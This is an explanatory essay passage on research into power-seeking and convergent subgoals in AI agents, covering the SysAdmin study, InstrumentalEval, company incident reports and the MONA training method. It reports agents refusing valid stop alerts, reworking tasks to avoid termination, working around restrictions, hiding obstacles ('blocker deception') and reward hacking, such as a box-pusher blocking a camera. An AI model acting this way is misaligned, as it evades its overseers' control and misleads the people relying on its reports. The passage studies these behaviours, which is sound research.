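*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested seven models for convergent subgoals by having them maintain a Linux computer, with jobs such as setting up user accounts and stopping runaway programs. Extra power might help with these tasks but was never necessary. A language model flagged 51 of 2,800 tasks as power-seeking, for example because the agent had gathered resources or changed the system in ways the task didn't require. Human reviewers agreed in 40 cases, or 1.4 per cent of all tasks. Adjusted rates for individual models ranged from zero to 5.6 per cent.

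Power-seeking was more common when agents struggled. The flagged share was 1.0 per cent in tasks that took up to five turns and 8.7 per cent in those that took 16 to 20. Among attempts at the same task, longer ones were also flagged more often. Longer attempts offer more opportunities to overstep, which probably explains part of the difference, and the rest is consistent with the finding about blocked routes.

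The models that finished the most work were not the ones that sought the most power. Opus 4.6 shows that a model can be both useful and safe, since it completed 75 to 81 per cent of its tasks, more than any other model, with an adjusted power-seeking rate of about 1 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, but Azarm and colleagues attribute much of that to hallucination, since it often started on later tasks before receiving the instructions. Grok 4 Fast had a rate of zero, but it was also less useful, because it gave up early on hard tasks and completed at most 43 per cent.

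Behaviour that looks like self-preservation can also come from concern about security. During some runs, the researchers sent the agent an alert, with a valid code, telling it to abandon its task. Opus 4.6 refused 60 to 70 per cent of these alerts and GPT-5.2 about 40 per cent. Opus's stated reason was that the message had come through the user's channel and was probably an attack by someone who had stolen the code. Such refusals are still a serious fault in an agent that people need to be able to stop.

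A research review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), reaches a similar conclusion on self-preservation, rating the evidence from the two studies it covers as weakly positive. One study tested 16 models in crises where a harmful act was the only way to preserve the goal, so the models may just have been solving the immediate problem. Neither study tested slower strategies, such as building up resources over a long project. *SysAdmin* doesn't test them either, because its longest runs consist of ten short tasks. On the open-ended view, agents would work on projects lasting weeks or months, and nobody has good measurements of convergent subgoals at that length.

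### Does reinforcement learning make it worse?

In 2025 Yufei He and colleagues published the InstrumentalEval benchmark to test whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Its 76 scenarios cover six categories of behaviour, including avoiding shutdown, self-replication and strategically appearing aligned. The tested model describes what it would do, and a second model judges whether the answer shows the relevant behaviour.

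Comparing two finished models can't show when such behaviour arises, so Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, ran the test on 16 snapshots from the training of one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think. The model first imitated examples, then learned from people's or models' preferences between answers, and finally went through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions.

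| Point in training | Answers judged instrumental |
|---|---|
| After imitating examples | 25.0% |
| After preference training | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Finished model | 11.8% |

More than half of the rise came before reinforcement learning began, and the finished model gave fewer such answers than it had at the start. The share also fell in a larger model from the same family, from 35.5 per cent at the first of these points to 22.4 per cent at the last. So reinforcement learning doesn't steadily push a model towards convergent subgoals.

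The exact figures are uncertain. At the peak, a second judge agreed with the first on only 55 per cent of the answers, little better than chance. The test also cut answers off at 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), so if the model had learned to reason at more length, more of its answers from late in training may have ended before they reached a plan.

It is also unclear how far the result applies to other training. Alparslan and colleagues point out that a grader for mathematics or code gives a model little reason to acquire resources or avoid shutdown. Much of the training on the fixed-list view would also involve short tasks with definite answers, so the result is reassuring there, but a year-long simulated job with a budget would reward different behaviour.

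### Restrictions that agents work around

The companies' own reports cover much newer models. In October 2026, Anthropic described unintended actions that Claude had taken during tests and internal use, some of them on real websites. For instance, Claude had submitted a form it shouldn't have and accessed data meant for paying users. In most of the reported cases, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considers the impact minimal.

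A month later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI had already found GPT-6 Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take actions such as making unauthorised transactions or gaining excessive access. On this measure, OpenAI's models have improved twice in a row while becoming more capable.

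The two companies' reports are compatible. Anthropic collected cases without saying how often they occur, so its report can't show whether Claude is getting better or worse. OpenAI compared its models under fixed conditions, but a simulated office may leave out the obstacles that lead to trouble on real websites. Most of Anthropic's cases also look like choosing a forbidden step to finish the current task, which an agent can do without trying to collect access for later.

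OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports one change for the worse, which it calls "blocker deception". In two tests, the GPT-6.2 models more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce this. An accountant who never found the contract and doesn't say so may do more damage than one who asks for too many passwords, because the finance director will sign the accounts believing that somebody has explained the credit.

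### Bounded tasks and human approval

Developers have several ways to get useful work from agents with less instrumental reasoning. The simplest is to give each task a definite end, a budget and only the access it needs, as Drexler proposes for his services. If the agent loses its access when the books are closed, it gains nothing by arranging a permanent password.

*SysAdmin* shows what can happen without such limits. Each run kept ten tasks in one continuous session, and the agent could see all their names. In some runs it also learned that its operators would terminate it if fewer than 70 per cent of its tasks passed. Opus 4.6 then often went back to repair tasks it had already handed in, and openly gave the threshold as its reason. Gemini 2.5 Pro started tasks before it was supposed to. Neither could have happened if each task had been given a fresh session.

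However, an agent that starts afresh every time can't learn the habits of an office, and the recent progress at unfamiliar games depended on letting models keep their thoughts or notes. There is a possible compromise in one of the tasks in *Instrumental Choices*, where an agent that handles support tickets is allowed to leave information for the next shift in an official queue, but not to keep hidden notes for itself. This way the agent still benefits from experience, and people can read what it passes on.

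Another way to limit an agent is to let it propose any subgoal but require human approval before it takes a step that matters. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tried something close to this with the two Gemini models on the three tasks that had produced the most shortcuts. With the official route blocked, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 attempts. Giving them an approved way to report the obstacle cut this to 4 of 18. Reminding them of the policy had the same effect, as did stating the limit in the instructions. The samples are small, but the results suggest that many agents break a rule partly because they haven't been given an acceptable way to stop.

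Approval takes up people's time, and it also relies on the agent reporting honestly. If the agent doesn't mention that a file was missing, nobody can approve a way around it.

### MONA: short-sighted training, far-sighted approval

Approval can also become part of training. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed a method at Google DeepMind whose name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest value of

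r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where r₀ is the immediate reward and the other terms are later rewards, each discounted by a further factor γ. MONA favours the action with the highest value of

r₀ + A,

where A is an overseer's judgement, made without seeing the outcome, of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn to take steps that pay off only in the long run. But it learns them because the overseer expected them to pay off, and a plan that works for reasons the overseer can't see earns nothing extra.

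In the archive example, ordinary training on a year's work teaches the agent to get the permanent password, which saves forty minutes in all. Getting the password takes fifteen minutes longer than making a single request, so under MONA the agent will choose it only if the overseer's approval outweighs the extra time. A finance director who regards permanent passwords as a security risk wouldn't give that approval.

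Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three experiments:

- *Writing programs.* A language model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned points for correct tests and for code that passed them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but very easy, and its programs did badly on a better set of tests that it hadn't seen. With MONA it scored lower on its own tests but wrote better programs.
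- *Judging loans.* A model summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided from the summary alone. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly, while the applicant's finances agreed with it only 70 per cent of the time. With ordinary training, the model never mentioned nationality but learned to make its summaries more or less favourable according to it. A Welsh teacher and an English one with identical finances got noticeably different summaries. With MONA, nationality had no such effect.
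- *Pushing boxes.* In a simple grid world, an agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole, and the game ended when a camera saw this happen. An agent that planned far enough ahead used one box to block the camera and then pushed both into the hole, for nearly two points instead of one. An agent trained with MONA pushed in a single box, as its designers wanted.

In all three cases, the unwanted strategy took at least two steps, and the early step was worthwhile only because of the later one. MONA removes the incentive for such preparation even if the overseer doesn't know what to look for. It doesn't prevent a single bad action that earns a high score, such as writing a program that simply contains the expected answers to the tests. It also doesn't prevent a model from pursuing goals it picked up elsewhere in training.

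The overseer also has to judge plans before seeing their results. In a variant of the loan experiment, approval depended on the outcome when a fixed copy of the model made the decision from the summary. The trained model again learned to slant its summaries, because slanted summaries led to better results. This requirement is inconvenient for developers, since outcomes are usually easier to collect than careful judgements.

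MONA's main drawback is that the agent won't learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't recognise as good. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo, playing the champion Lee Sedol, made a move that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer would have marked it down, so an agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned to play it. Developers can reduce this problem by letting the agent look a few steps ahead and relying on the overseer's approval beyond that. In the grid world, this helped when the overseer's judgements were unreliable, but when the agent looked too far ahead it returned to the trick with the camera. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, which they thought people could still monitor well enough. They intended it for much more capable systems.

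Using MONA may reduce performance only slightly in many jobs, even if the open-ended view is right, because it is usually easier to judge a plan than to invent one. The finance director might never have thought of looking for a rebate clause, but would see the point at once when an agent suggested it. The best strategies in mathematics or Go may be much harder to recognise in advance, but developers have less need of MONA there because a proof checker or the rules of the game can grade the result reliably. The difficult cases are jobs such as running a company for ten years, in which a good plan may look foolish to everyone at the start and nobody can score the outcome properly at the end.
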